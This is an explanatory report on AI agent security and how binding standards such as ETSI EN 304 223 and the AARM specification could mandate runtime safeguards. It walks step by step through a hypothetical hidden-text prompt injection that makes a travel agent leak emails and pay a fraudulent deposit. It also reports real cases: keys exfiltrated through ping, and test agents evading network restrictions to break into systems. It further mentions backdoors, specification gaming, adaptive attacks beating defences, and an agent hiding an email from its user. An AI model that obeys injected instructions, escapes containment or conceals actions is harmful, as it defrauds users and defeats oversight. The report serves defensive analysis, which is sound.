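# Mandatory technical requirements in binding security standards for AI agents

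## What an AI agent is and how its security fails in use

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps, to reach a goal. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a mail client, a web browser or a payment service, so a security failure can result in money being sent, files deleted or data leaked. Governments and standards bodies are now deciding which safeguards to require at runtime, while the agent is reading inputs and taking actions, and which only to recommend. A safeguard becomes compulsory when a standard words it as a mandatory requirement, which a product must meet to conform, and a law obliges someone to follow that standard. China, the European Union and the United States have so far made different choices. The safeguards they can sensibly require depend on how agents work and how they fail.

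### The agent loop

According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), an AI agent must have at least one generative AI model and scaffolding, the surrounding software that gives the model access to tools. Six security agencies from five countries also include outside data sources, memory and privileges, meaning the agent's permissions to use tools and systems, in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026).

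*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the parts of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, work together. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to a program outside the model. The software, not the model, carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model returns a message to the user.

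The model's context is all the input it receives at a given step. The context grows until the software condenses it, so text that a tool returned at the third step is usually still there at the thirtieth and can influence every choice in between.

One example of an AI agent is an assistant that reads its user's email, books travel and pays by card. The user asks for a hotel near next month's conference in Lisbon for under €200 a night. The model calls the mail search tool, and the software returns the organiser's email with the dates. The model then requests a web search, the pages of three hotels, a booking form and finally a card payment. The user receives a message that the room is booked, but sees none of the intermediate steps unless the provider has built in a pause for approval.

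### A prompt injection, step by step

Suppose one of the three hotel pages contains a paragraph in white type on a white background. According to this paragraph, an AI assistant can hold the advertised rate only by forwarding the guest's recent correspondence to a "verification" address and paying a €150 deposit into a separate account.

1. The model calls for the page, and the software fetches all of its text, including the paragraph that no human visitor sees.
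2. The software appends the text to the context, where it joins the user's request and the organiser's email.
3. The model treats the paragraph as part of the job and returns a tool call to send the emails.
4. The software checks whether the assistant has permission to send mail. It does, so the mail goes out.
5. The deposit follows in the same way. The assistant books the room and reports success.

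This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent acts for the attacker. The attacker didn't need a password or a flaw in the mail or card software.

Attackers already use the technique from the imaginary hotel example. The security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments, as Mascellino reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026). In October another company, Barracuda, found phishing emails that targeted both human readers and AI assistants, according to Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026). Not every sender is a typical criminal. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company had been sending AI agents prompts designed to obtain local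 data and the agents' operating instructions, as part of its measures against abuse, and that it has said it will stop. Researchers also keep finding new weaknesses. In July four teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days, and Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) lists a browser agent and an agent's stored memory among the targets.

The travel assistant is an easy target because its context contains confidential information, it has access to untrusted outside content, and it can act on the outside world. *The Framing Gap* (2026) identifies this combination as likely to cause leaks. Removing any one of the three would stop the theft of the emails, but it would also remove most of the reason for having the assistant.

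### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

SQL injection is an older, similar problem. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the command's structure before the visitor's text goes in, so the database can never interpret that text as a command.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against expecting prompt injection to have the same cure as SQL injection. A language model processes commands and content in the same way, predicting the next token (a small unit of text) from all the text so far. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a database query has a grammar that a parser can use to separate code from data, while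 natural language does not. Developers can label the parts of a prompt, and Codex ranks system instructions above the user's. But the model only learns to give the labels weight, and nothing forces it to obey them.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that attacks cannot be perfectly prevented in a model that represents instructions and data in one shared space without an enforced separation between them. The proof does not rule out defences that make attacks rarer, or safeguards outside the model. This fits the experimental results so far, which *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of agent failures and remedies, summarises as partial risk reduction.

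Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that even a perfect separation would not be enough. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved the request. The email need not contain any instruction to the agent. The right response depends on whether the approval is real, and a defence that makes the agent ignore every outside claim will also make it ignore genuine approvals.

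The test used 4,200 pairs of work emails. The emails in each pair were identical except for one clause, which either asserted some authority for the assistant to act or made a neutral request. Two of Meta's injection detectors, given only the email, could hardly tell the versions apart. They scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The test is hard for tools trained to catch phrases like "ignore all instructions", and the email alone cannot show what the user has authorised, but attackers can still write emails of this kind.

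Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian draw an informal impossibility argument from such cases. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts about its setting, such as who is asking, who will receive the information and on what authority. An attacker can lie about any of these facts to make an improper action look appropriate. Even an agent that has those facts right can be misled by a false reason to act, such as a claim that an important client is about to leave. The agent often has no way to tell whether a claim is true when it must decide, so any fixed rule will either let some attacks through or block some honest requests. The argument is weakest where somebody can check the claim. The travel assistant could ask its user about the €150, but it would then have to interrupt the user every time an honest hotel asked for a deposit.

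### Why access control does not settle the matter

The usual remedy for untrustworthy software is to limit what it can access. That helps with agents, but in the hotel case the assistant never exceeded its permissions. It was allowed to read mail to find the conference dates, send mail to reply to hotels, and make payments. The harm came from combining permissions, which let the assistant send private text from the mailbox to an address that a stranger had put on a web page.

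*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several US universities, among others, makes the general point that access control determines whether an agent may use a resource, but not where the information goes afterwards. In one of the eleven real attacks the paper examines, a prompt hidden in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read secret keys on a developer's machine. The agent then ran `ping`, a command that tests a network connection, and the keys left the machine inside the address lookup that the command triggers. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but by mistake it let `ping` run without approval.

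Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs, would narrow such openings. It is harder to apply here than in ordinary software. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions in advance. The access the travel assistant needs depends on what the user requests, and it may change partway through the task, for example if the first hotel is full. Granting enough access for every possible trip would give the assistant far more than it needs for any particular trip.

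David C applies an older computer security term, "confused deputy", to this situation. It means a program with privileges that an attacker, who lacks them, can trick into using them on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable", so a designer should assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools and ask whether that would be tolerable. It plainly would not be for an assistant with access to a full mailbox and a payment card with no limit.

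### Three classes of risk

Prompt injection is the best-documented way for an agent to do harm, but not the only one. NIST's request, which its Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued in January 2026, describes three classes of risk that come from the AI model rather than from ordinary software bugs. It covers agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves and excludes chatbots that do not act autonomously.

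**Hostile inputs.** The model is sound, but an attacker controls something it reads. The hotel page belongs here.

A **compromised model** is one that someone has tampered with before it reaches the user. A backdoor, for instance, could make the travel assistant behave normally until a certain phrase appears in an email, then send payments elsewhere.

An agent with **misaligned objectives** can do harm in pursuing its goal even when nobody attacks it. NIST's example is specification gaming, in which a model follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose. If told to get the lowest price, the assistant might book with a corporate discount code it found in an old email, even though the user has no right to use it.

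The boundaries between these classes are a little unclear. NIST's request puts data poisoning, the corruption of a model's training data, with adversarial attacks in the first class. NIST's summary four days later, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, lists data poisoning under insecure models. The second placement is more useful for deciding on safeguards, because a poisoned model is already defective when it arrives and filtering its inputs won't fix it.

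The third class also has a real example. During internal tests at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards switched off, agents got around their network restrictions and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses the incident as a containment failure in which no outside attacker directed the agents.

The classes matter to someone writing a standard because some safeguards cover more of them than others. A detector for suspicious text in web pages covers only hostile inputs. A €500 limit enforced by the payment software holds whether a hidden instruction, a backdoor or an overzealous model caused the payment, though it doesn't prevent a €150 fraud. NIST has since published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, and intends the replies to inform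 voluntary guidelines.

### Where safeguards sit, and who controls them

Developers apply some safeguards during training and development. *SecPO* (2026), for example, presents a form of adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks during training so that it learns to ignore injected instructions. Runtime safeguards work while the deployed agent is acting, such as limits on tools, a pause for human approval before a payment, and a record of each tool call. A permission that an engineer sets before launch counts as a runtime safeguard if the software enforces it during use.

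The difference matters for regulation because a buyer cannot readily inspect the effects of training inside a model, and those effects can surprise even the developer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave a model trained against prompt injection a set of emails that it had no authority to answer. It replied to more than 85% of them, while the model it was built from replied to about half. An approval step or a spending limit is easier to find and test. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority accordingly advises organisations, in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), to consider fixed system-level rules rather than prompt instructions, especially for riskier actions. It still allows for model-based safeguards where fixed rules cannot capture the risk, as with harmful content.

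A legal duty must also apply to someone. IMDA's framework sets out a chain of five parties, counting platform and system providers together as the agent provider.

| Party | In the travel example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the model | Training, and the model's resistance to attack |
| Agent provider | The company that builds and sells the assistant | The loop, approval steps and logs |
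| Tool operator | The mail, booking and card services | What each tool accepts, and from whom |
| Deployer | The employer that gives the assistant to its staff | Which accounts and data the assistant can reach |
| User | The employee who is travelling | The request, and any approvals |

One organisation can hold several of these roles, as when a bank builds an agent for its own staff. The hotel website holds none of them, so a duty on the five parties will not bind the source of the attack. A rule addressed to the agent provider alone could also miss tools that other parties supply. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, a closed-off area that limits what a program can touch, covers only the command tool that Codex supplies. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

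These parties might have to provide three kinds of safeguards. Prevention stops a harmful action before it takes effect. For example, the payment software could refuse a transfer to an account the user has never approved. Audit means recording what the agent did and examining the record afterwards. The user's employer could then see which emails the agent sent and which page it had read just before. Verification means checking, by test, inspection or proof, that a required safeguard exists and works. A tester could plant a hidden instruction on a dummy hotel page and see whether the payment software refuses the resulting transfer.

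## What makes a security requirement mandatory and a standard binding

"Mandatory" can describe a clause within a standard or a standard that is binding, meaning that law, or a rule with legal force, obliges someone to follow it. A voluntary standard can contain mandatory requirements, and a binding standard can include optional recommendations.

### The verbs in a standard

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a good example of why mandatory requirements should be distinguished from binding standards. ETSI is one of three bodies that the EU recognises as makers of European standards. The standard is based on the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). The ETSI standard covers AI systems in general and has no provisions specific to agents. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design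 to disposal.

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | 1. Train staff in AI security threats. 2. Design for security as well as function. 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks. 4. Enable human responsibility. |
| Development | 5. Track and protect assets. 6. Secure the infrastructure. 7. Secure the supply chain. 8. Document data, models and prompts. 9. Test and evaluate. |
| Deployment | 10. Inform and support users and others affected. |
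| Maintenance | 11. Supply updates and patches. 12. Monitor the system's behaviour. |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly. |

Each principle contains numbered provisions, and the verb in a provision determines whether it is mandatory. The drafting rules in the ETSI Directives (2026) reserve "shall" for requirements "from which no deviation is permitted" if a product is to conform. "Should" indicates a recommendation, and "may" indicates a permission. The rules ban "must" except in direct quotations. ETSI bases them on the ISO/IEC Directives, which have long barred the word so that readers do not mistake a document's requirements for legal obligations.

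ETSI's *Writing World Class Standards*, a guide for drafters, explains that an implementer is expected to follow a recommendation, expressed with "should", unless there is a strong reason not to. But a product that ignores a recommendation still conforms to the standard.

Of the 72 numbered provisions in EN 304 223, 49 contain a "shall" and 23 only recommend. The balance is different for safeguards that operate at runtime. Principles 4 and 12, on human responsibility and monitoring, have nine provisions between them, and seven are recommendations. These are the provisions that matter most for an agent:

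| Safeguard | Provision | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Access to other systems "only provided as required for functionality", and risk-assessed | shall |
| Logging | "System Operators shall log system and user actions" | shall |
| Log analysis | "System Operators should analyse their logs" | should |
| Monitoring | Watch performance over time for changes that could affect security | should |
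| Human oversight | "incorporate and maintain capabilities to enable human oversight" | should |
| Oversight relied on as a risk control | Build, verify and maintain the technical measures behind it | shall |
| Testing | Test the system before deployment | shall |
| Independent testing | Use independent security testers with relevant skills | should |

ETSI's "System Operator" is roughly the deployer, and its "Developer" covers both the model developer and the agent provider. An employer that gives the travel assistant to its staff would therefore have to log what the assistant does, but it could conform without anyone reading the log. The permissions clause would not have prevented the hotel attack either, because the assistant's access to mail and payments was "required for functionality".

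### Why "shall" does not bind a company

A company that has never claimed to meet ETSI's standard EN 304 223 does not break the law merely by failing to meet its "shall" requirements. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which governs European standards, defines a standard as a technical specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". In its announcement of EN 304 223, ETSI (2026) describes itself as an independent, not-for-profit body with over 900 member organisations. It has no power to legislate, so it cannot make compliance compulsory.

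Companies are as free to ignore a national edition of EN 304 223 as the European one. The "national transposition dates" on the standard's front pages can suggest otherwise, because the phrase is more familiar from EU directives, which governments have to turn into national law. Here the dates apply to national standards bodies, which had until 30 September 2026 to publish the text as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

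*A world first* (2026), ETSI's own publicity for EN 304 223, connects the standard's European status with "alignment with European legislation, including the EU AI Act". Alignment makes the standard useful to a company preparing for the Act, but it has no legal effect. To have legal effect, the standard would have to be a harmonised standard, which by definition starts from a request by the European Commission. ETSI has one approval procedure for standards that answer such requests and another for standards that its members propose, and EN 304 223 went through the second.

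If a company advertises conformity with a standard that requires logs but keeps none, its claim is false, and a misled customer may have a remedy under contract or consumer law. The wrong is the false claim, so a competitor that also keeps no logs but does not claim conformity has not committed it.

### How a standard acquires legal force

**Statute.** A legislature can order everyone who makes or sells a type of product to meet a standard. Under China's Standardization Law, nobody may produce, sell or import a product that fails a mandatory national standard, and the government plans to issue such a standard for AI agents. Such a law is fairly easy to enforce because the authority only has to show that a product missed a requirement and need not wait for anyone to suffer harm.

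A regulation can incorporate by reference a standard that somebody else wrote, which gives the standard the force of the regulation. US federal agencies can incorporate only a specific edition, so a later version has no force until the agency amends its rule. Nevada law, by contrast, requires businesses that accept payment cards to comply with the current version of PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, so a private council can change what those businesses have to do. For agents, a fixed edition could be out of date within a year or two, but a rule that always adopts the current edition would let a standards committee write law without further approval.

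Lawmakers can also pick out single clauses of a standard. In 2024 the UK introduced three security requirements for connected consumer devices, covering passwords, the reporting of security flaws and information about how long updates will last. Its regulations accept compliance with the matching provisions of ETSI's consumer device standard and leave the rest of that standard voluntary. The Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* describes a companion ETSI specification, already available by then, for assessing products against the standard. Germany's cybersecurity agency credits this specification with making test results comparable. The equivalent for EN 304 223 was still in development when the trade association techUK published *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

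**Harmonised standards.** The EU mostly prefers a softer arrangement, which works in stages:

1. An EU law sets out "essential requirements" in general terms. ETSI's guide for drafters gives the example "the equipment shall not cause injury to the user".
2. The Commission asks a European standards body to write a standard that supplies the detail, and sets a deadline.
3. If the body accepts, its experts draft the text and representatives of the national standards bodies vote on it.
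4. The Commission and the standards body assess whether the result fits the request.
5. If the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal.

A product that meets the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. The maker can also prove compliance without following the standard. For the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, the European bodies are preparing a separate draft, prEN 18282. The system may also change, since the Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the one from 2012 (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

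Buyers can impose a standard through procurement, without new legislation. For example, a ministry can reject bids from suppliers whose agents do not conform. *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, written by Hall for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, presents EN 304 223 as a baseline that organisations can cite in procurement and supplier requirements. A supplier can decline the business, but if the buyer is large enough, building one conforming product may be cheaper than maintaining two versions.

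**Contract.** Private companies can also make a standard binding on each other by contract, since a promise to conform turns every "shall" into a contractual duty. EN 304 223 encourages this. A Developer or System Operator that works with an outside provider must carry out due diligence and should ensure that the provider follows the standard too. Most shops outside Nevada have to follow PCI DSS because of their contracts with banks and payment companies. However, usually only the parties can enforce a contract. If the travel assistant leaked a client's emails, the client would normally have no claim under the agreement between the employer and the agent provider.

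**Sector supervision.** In banking, insurance and other licensed sectors, a supervisor can inspect a company, order changes and ultimately withdraw its licence. A standard the supervisor recommends may not be legally binding, but a bank that departs from it should expect to explain why. Not all official guidance carries that pressure. The *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, states that it is not binding and offers practical recommendations on the AI Act until harmonised standards are ready.

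**Courts.** Courts can also consider a standard after something has gone wrong. Suppose the travel assistant's user sues the provider for negligence over the lost €150. The court has to decide whether the provider took reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence of what a careful company would have done. Meeting or missing the standard rarely decides the case by itself. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tug owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radio receivers, even though most of the industry did without them. By the same reasoning, an agent provider could meet every clause of a weak standard and still lose. This gives companies a reason to consider precautions the standard doesn't require, but they learn what the law required of them only after the harm, often years later.

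### Three cases that strain the definitions

Once a harmonised standard exists, a small company that wants to sell the travel assistant in the EU is still free to design its own safeguards and hire experts to argue that they satisfy the law. But if that costs ten times as much as testing against the standard, the company has little practical choice. The EU's Court of Justice noted in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024) that the extra cost and administrative difficulty may make any route other than the standard hard or even impossible to use.

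The standard is still not binding under the definition used here. In a dispute, departing from it is not itself an offence, and the authority has to consider whether the product meets the law. But the company has lost the presumption and has to produce its own evidence. A government estimating the burden of such a standard should count it as compulsory for small firms, whatever its formal status.

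Those firms are worse off if there is no standard to follow. The Commission wants to cut the average time for making one from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). In the meantime, some laws let it adopt its own "common specifications". According to a European Parliament summary, it can do so when there is no harmonised standard, when the standards bodies have refused the request, or when their work is late or does not fit the request. *Common Specifications*, from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), argues for limiting them to well-defined exceptional cases, with better safeguards to make the drafting transparent and inclusive.

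A qualifier such as "where appropriate" can weaken a "shall". EN 304 223 qualifies several requirements this way. Developers have to provide security updates "where possible". System Operators have to apply controls to the risks they find, but based on considerations that include "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance". An employer with a high risk tolerance could therefore decide that a pause before payments costs too much, and still conform.

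A requirement can have conditions and still be mandatory if anyone can check which condition applies. ETSI's guide for drafters gives the example of equipment that has to be red if installed in an emergency vehicle and blue in any other vehicle. The requirement covers both cases. "Where appropriate", by contrast, leaves the company to judge whether it has a duty at all. A clause with that phrase is mandatory in form but only requires the company to make a decision, and without a written record an inspector cannot tell whether it did. A drafter can fix much of this by setting a default and requiring a written reason for any departure. EN 304 223 partly addresses the problem for updates by requiring a Developer that cannot provide them to have other means of reducing the risk.

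Some provisions make risk assessment mandatory without requiring a particular safeguard. For example, Developers and System Operators "shall analyse threats and manage security risks to their systems". A company with no analysis fails this requirement, but two providers of travel assistants could both meet it if one blocks payments to unknown accounts and the other documents that it accepts the risk of small frauds.

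The rule on human oversight requires working technical measures only "where human oversight is a risk control". This gives providers a reason to leave oversight out of their risk assessments, because a provider whose assessment relies on user approval has to build and maintain the approval step properly. A provider that leaves oversight out still has to manage the risk some other way.

At the opposite extreme, another provision requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". If "withstand" means resisting every prompt injection, no agent that reads web pages can comply, because no known defence stops them all. Otherwise, an assessor would have to decide how much resistance is enough, since the clause gives no number.

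### The parts of an enforceable clause

An authority or court can apply a requirement without guesswork only if the requirement specifies who must do what and when, how compliance can be tested, and what follows a breach. ETSI's guide advises drafters on most of these points. It rejects "the bitstreams shall be aggregated", which does not identify the component responsible, in favour of "the multiplexer shall aggregate the bitstreams". It also rejects requiring a response "immediately", which no test can confirm, in favour of requiring one within 30 milliseconds.

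The logging clause in EN 304 223 makes the System Operator responsible for logging "system and user actions". It does not specify whether a log entry must include the contents of each tool call, how soon the operator must write the entry, or how long the operator must keep it. Two testers could therefore reasonably disagree about whether a given log passes.

A standard on its own usually lacks the last of the five parts, the consequences. ETSI's drafting rules exclude contractual terms on matters such as claims and guarantees, and a private body cannot impose fines. The consequences have to come from the statute, contract or other source that gives the standard its legal force.

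The following clause would have stopped the €150 deposit in the hotel attack, assuming a statute makes the standard binding on anyone who sells such an assistant.

| Part | Draft clause for the travel assistant |
|---|---|
| Who | The agent provider |
| What | shall block every payment to a payee whom the user has not already approved, until the user approves the payee and the amount on a screen that the model can neither alter nor operate. |
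| When | The block shall apply before any money leaves, on every task, from the first day of sale. If the user has not answered within 15 minutes, the provider's software shall cancel the payment. |
| How tested | Before release, and after every change to the approval software, an independent tester shall send it 100 requests to pay unapproved payees. The tester shall refuse 50 and leave 50 unanswered. If a single payment goes through, the assistant fails. The tester shall then approve 10 more requests, all of which must go through. |
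| What follows a breach | The provider shall switch off payments until the assistant passes, and refund any user who lost money. The authority may fine the provider or stop sales. |

The tester sends the requests straight to the approval software rather than trying to trick the model with a hidden instruction, because the same trick can work on one attempt and fail on the next, and the block has to hold even when the model is completely fooled. The test includes ten approved payments because software that refused everything would otherwise pass. The figures of 15 minutes and 100 requests are judgement calls, but a company can build to them and an inspector can check them.

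The clause interrupts the user even for legitimate deposits, and people who see many confirmation screens may start approving them without reading them. It also does not address the email theft. A matching clause for outgoing mail would be harder to write, because whenever the assistant first contacts a hotel, it writes to an address the user has never approved.

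## Preventing harmful actions before they happen

The payment block in the draft clause works because it sits between the model's request and the software that carries it out. Other safeguards limit the agent's access before a task starts or interrupt a task already running. Some developers instead rely on the model, or a second model, to recognise an attack. Recent experiments suggest that safeguards outside the model work better, but the strictest can prevent an agent from finishing much of its ordinary work.

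### Safeguards around the tool call

An agent needs credentials, the keys or tokens that prove to a mail or payment service that it may act. Many agents hold permanent credentials that grant more access than they need. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, gives the example of a calendar assistant with administrator rights over a company's whole Google Workspace. A safer design issues a credential for one task, or even one call, and lets it expire within minutes. A token issued for reading mail then can't be used to send it, and a thief who copies the token has little time to use it.

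Denying tools by default means the provider lists what the agent may use and the software refuses everything else. A list of banned tools fails as soon as somebody adds a tool and forgets to ban it.

Isolation limits the damage when an agent runs code. A container gives the agent's programs their own view of the files and network, but it shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a program can escape through a flaw in the kernel. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware, which leaves a program a much narrower layer to break through. Virtual machines need more memory and start more slowly than containers, though stripped-down "micro-VMs", which *Trustworthy Agentic AI* includes among its proposed defences, reduce both drawbacks. Neither containers nor virtual machines help much if the developer leaves the network open. The environment would have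 needed to block address lookups as well as ordinary connections to stop the `ping` leak from Claude Code.

While a task is running, software can check each tool call against written rules before carrying it out. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype policy engine that does this. The engine reduces each call to who is acting, the requested action and what it would affect, then looks for a rule that permits it. If it finds none, or if the engine crashes or times out, the software refuses the call. The model has no part in the decision. Each check took under 10 milliseconds in preliminary measurements on one machine, so speed is a weak argument against checking every call.

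Spending and rate limits are cruder controls that cap how much an agent can spend or how many actions it can take in a given time. These caps matter because agents can make hundreds of tool calls a minute. Human approval requirements pause the agent before an irreversible action, such as a bank transfer.

A stop function ends the agent's loop, cancels its pending calls and withdraws its credentials. It has to work from outside the model, because a hijacked model may keep running after a request to stop. Stopping can also leave a task half done, such as when the assistant has paid for a room but not finished booking it.

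If the travel assistant opens the hotel page with only one of these safeguards in place, each part of the attack succeeds or fails as follows.

| Safeguard | Email theft | €150 deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials for the task | Fails if the credential covers only reading mail; succeeds if the user also wanted the assistant to write to hotels | Fails if the credential works only for the hotel the user chose |
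| Tools denied by default | Succeeds, because sending mail is on the list | Succeeds, because payment is on the list |
| Container or virtual machine | Succeeds, because the mail service is outside it | Succeeds, because the payment service is outside it |
| Policy check on every call | Fails if a rule forbids writing to addresses from web pages, but so does a first message to an honest hotel | Fails if a rule forbids paying unapproved accounts |
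| Spending and rate limits | Succeeds, because one email is enough | Succeeds, but may leave too little for the room, so the user finds out |
| Human approval | Fails if the user reads the address and refuses | Fails if the user questions the account |
| Stop function | Succeeds unless somebody notices within seconds | Succeeds unless the payment is still pending |

Default denial and isolation don't stop this attack, because it uses only tools the assistant needs. They matter more for coding agents, which can run almost any program. The policy check works best, but somebody has to write a rule that distinguishes the attacker's address from the hotel's, and the two can look alike.

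### How AARM decides on an action

AARM, which Errico published in February 2026, is an open specification for software that checks actions in this way. It isn't a product, and Errico reports no measurements of how well it works. The specification treats the model and the software running its loop as possibly compromised, so it places the security boundary where a request turns into an action. A conforming system handles each action in five steps:

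1. It intercepts the request before it reaches the tool, and notes the tool, the operation, the parameters (such as an email's recipient and text), the time and the identities behind the request.
2. It adds the session's history, which Errico writes as Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ ∪ {aₙ, oₙ, δₙ}. The context after action *n* is the earlier context plus the action *a*, its output *o* and signals derived from them, *δ*, such as how confidential the data was.
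3. A policy engine evaluates the action and the context together, against both the organisation's rules and the user's original request.
4. The engine returns one of five decisions: allow, deny, modify the parameters, ask a human, or defer until more information arrives.
5. The system enforces the decision and signs a record of it for later audit.

Errico sorts the difficult actions into four classes, according to how much the context can change the answer.

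| Class | Starting point | What context can do | Travel example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Deny | Nothing | Sending anything to a known criminal domain |
| Context-dependent deny | Allow | Turn a permitted action into a refusal | Emailing an outsider after reading confidential mail |
| Context-dependent allow | Deny | Permit the action, or send it to a human | Cancelling a booking because the user asked to change hotels |
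| Context-dependent defer | Allow or deny | Suspend the action while the evidence is thin or contradictory | Paying a deposit when the web page and the booking service name different payees |

The system must defer an action when a rule depends on information it doesn't have yet, when two rules of equal priority conflict, or when its confidence falls below a set threshold. Any action that needs the deferred action's result waits too. If the issue isn't resolved within a time limit, the system denies the action.

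Errico's sample rule against data theft would block the email theft. It denies any email to an outside domain once the session has accessed personal data, and the assistant has read the user's mailbox before it opens the hotel page. The same rule would also stop the assistant from asking an honest hotel about late check-in. Labelling the organiser's email as harmless would solve that, but AARM requires the system to treat data as highly sensitive when no label, pattern or rule classifies it.

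The deposit is harder to catch. One optional feature, semantic distance, measures how far an action differs from the user's request. A separate model turns both into lists of numbers, and the system computes *d* = 1 − cos(request, action), which is near 0 when the two are about the same thing. A hotel deposit is very close to a request to book a hotel. The measure compares topics, not account ownership, so the fraud would probably pass unless a separate rule restricted payees. The decision also depends on a learned model again, and an attacker can choose words that produce a low distance.

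The check can run in four places. Errico calls them architectures, and each requires the organisation to trust something different.

| Architecture | Where the check runs | What the organisation must trust | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol gateway | A proxy between the agent and its tools | That the network sends all tool traffic through the proxy | Direct web requests, local files and shell commands |
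| SDK (code added to the agent) | Inside the agent's own software | That every route to a tool passes through the added code | Any route the developers forgot |
| Kernel monitor | The operating system | The kernel | The meaning of an action: it sees a connection, not an email |
| Vendor integration | Inside the vendor's service | That the vendor runs the check before every action | Whatever the vendor doesn't disclose |

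The SDK has the most access to the user's request and the agent's reasoning, but it runs inside the software that AARM treats as possibly compromised. A gateway is harder to bypass but has less of this context. The kernel monitor is the hardest to bypass, but it would capture only encrypted traffic between the travel assistant and the mail provider, which couldn't be used to distinguish a reply to the hotel from a theft. Errico therefore doesn't accept a kernel monitor alone as AARM.

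A company that rents the assistant as an online service doesn't control the network, the code or the machine, so it depends on the vendor for a place to attach checks. If the vendor offers none, the company can still limit the tools it runs itself. All four architectures rely on the policy engine, the people who write its rules and, to a lesser degree, the tools and the human approvers. An attacker who controls the engine can approve any action.

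### Relying on the model to recognise an attack

Outside checks require software that someone must build and maintain. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) objects that the stricter designs add delay and force developers to restructure their applications. Most of its alternative works inside the model's context. Tags mark which text comes from the user and which from a tool, and security instructions tell the model to reject hostile content. Signatures show whether anyone has altered an input, and one part of A2AS enforces permissions in ordinary code. But the tags and instructions work only as far as the model obeys them. Joshi and colleagues point out that *A2AS* itself acknowledges that variations in a model's reasoning can lead it to comply only in part.

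Developers can also train the model to resist injections, or screen its input with a second model, called a classifier. An attacker can keep rewording the page until one version gets past either defense, but rewording doesn't work against a spending cap.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get round a model's rules) by letting automated search and human testers adapt their attacks to each defence. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the papers that introduced them had reported success rates near zero. Two of the defences worked by marking text in the prompt or repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive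 search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

The largest recent test of the models themselves was a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan and sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Dziemian, Lin and others, including researchers from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), analysed the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios where agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. Each participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email, and usually had to make the agent take a specific harmful action without revealing the attack in its final message to the user. In one scenario, the participant had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

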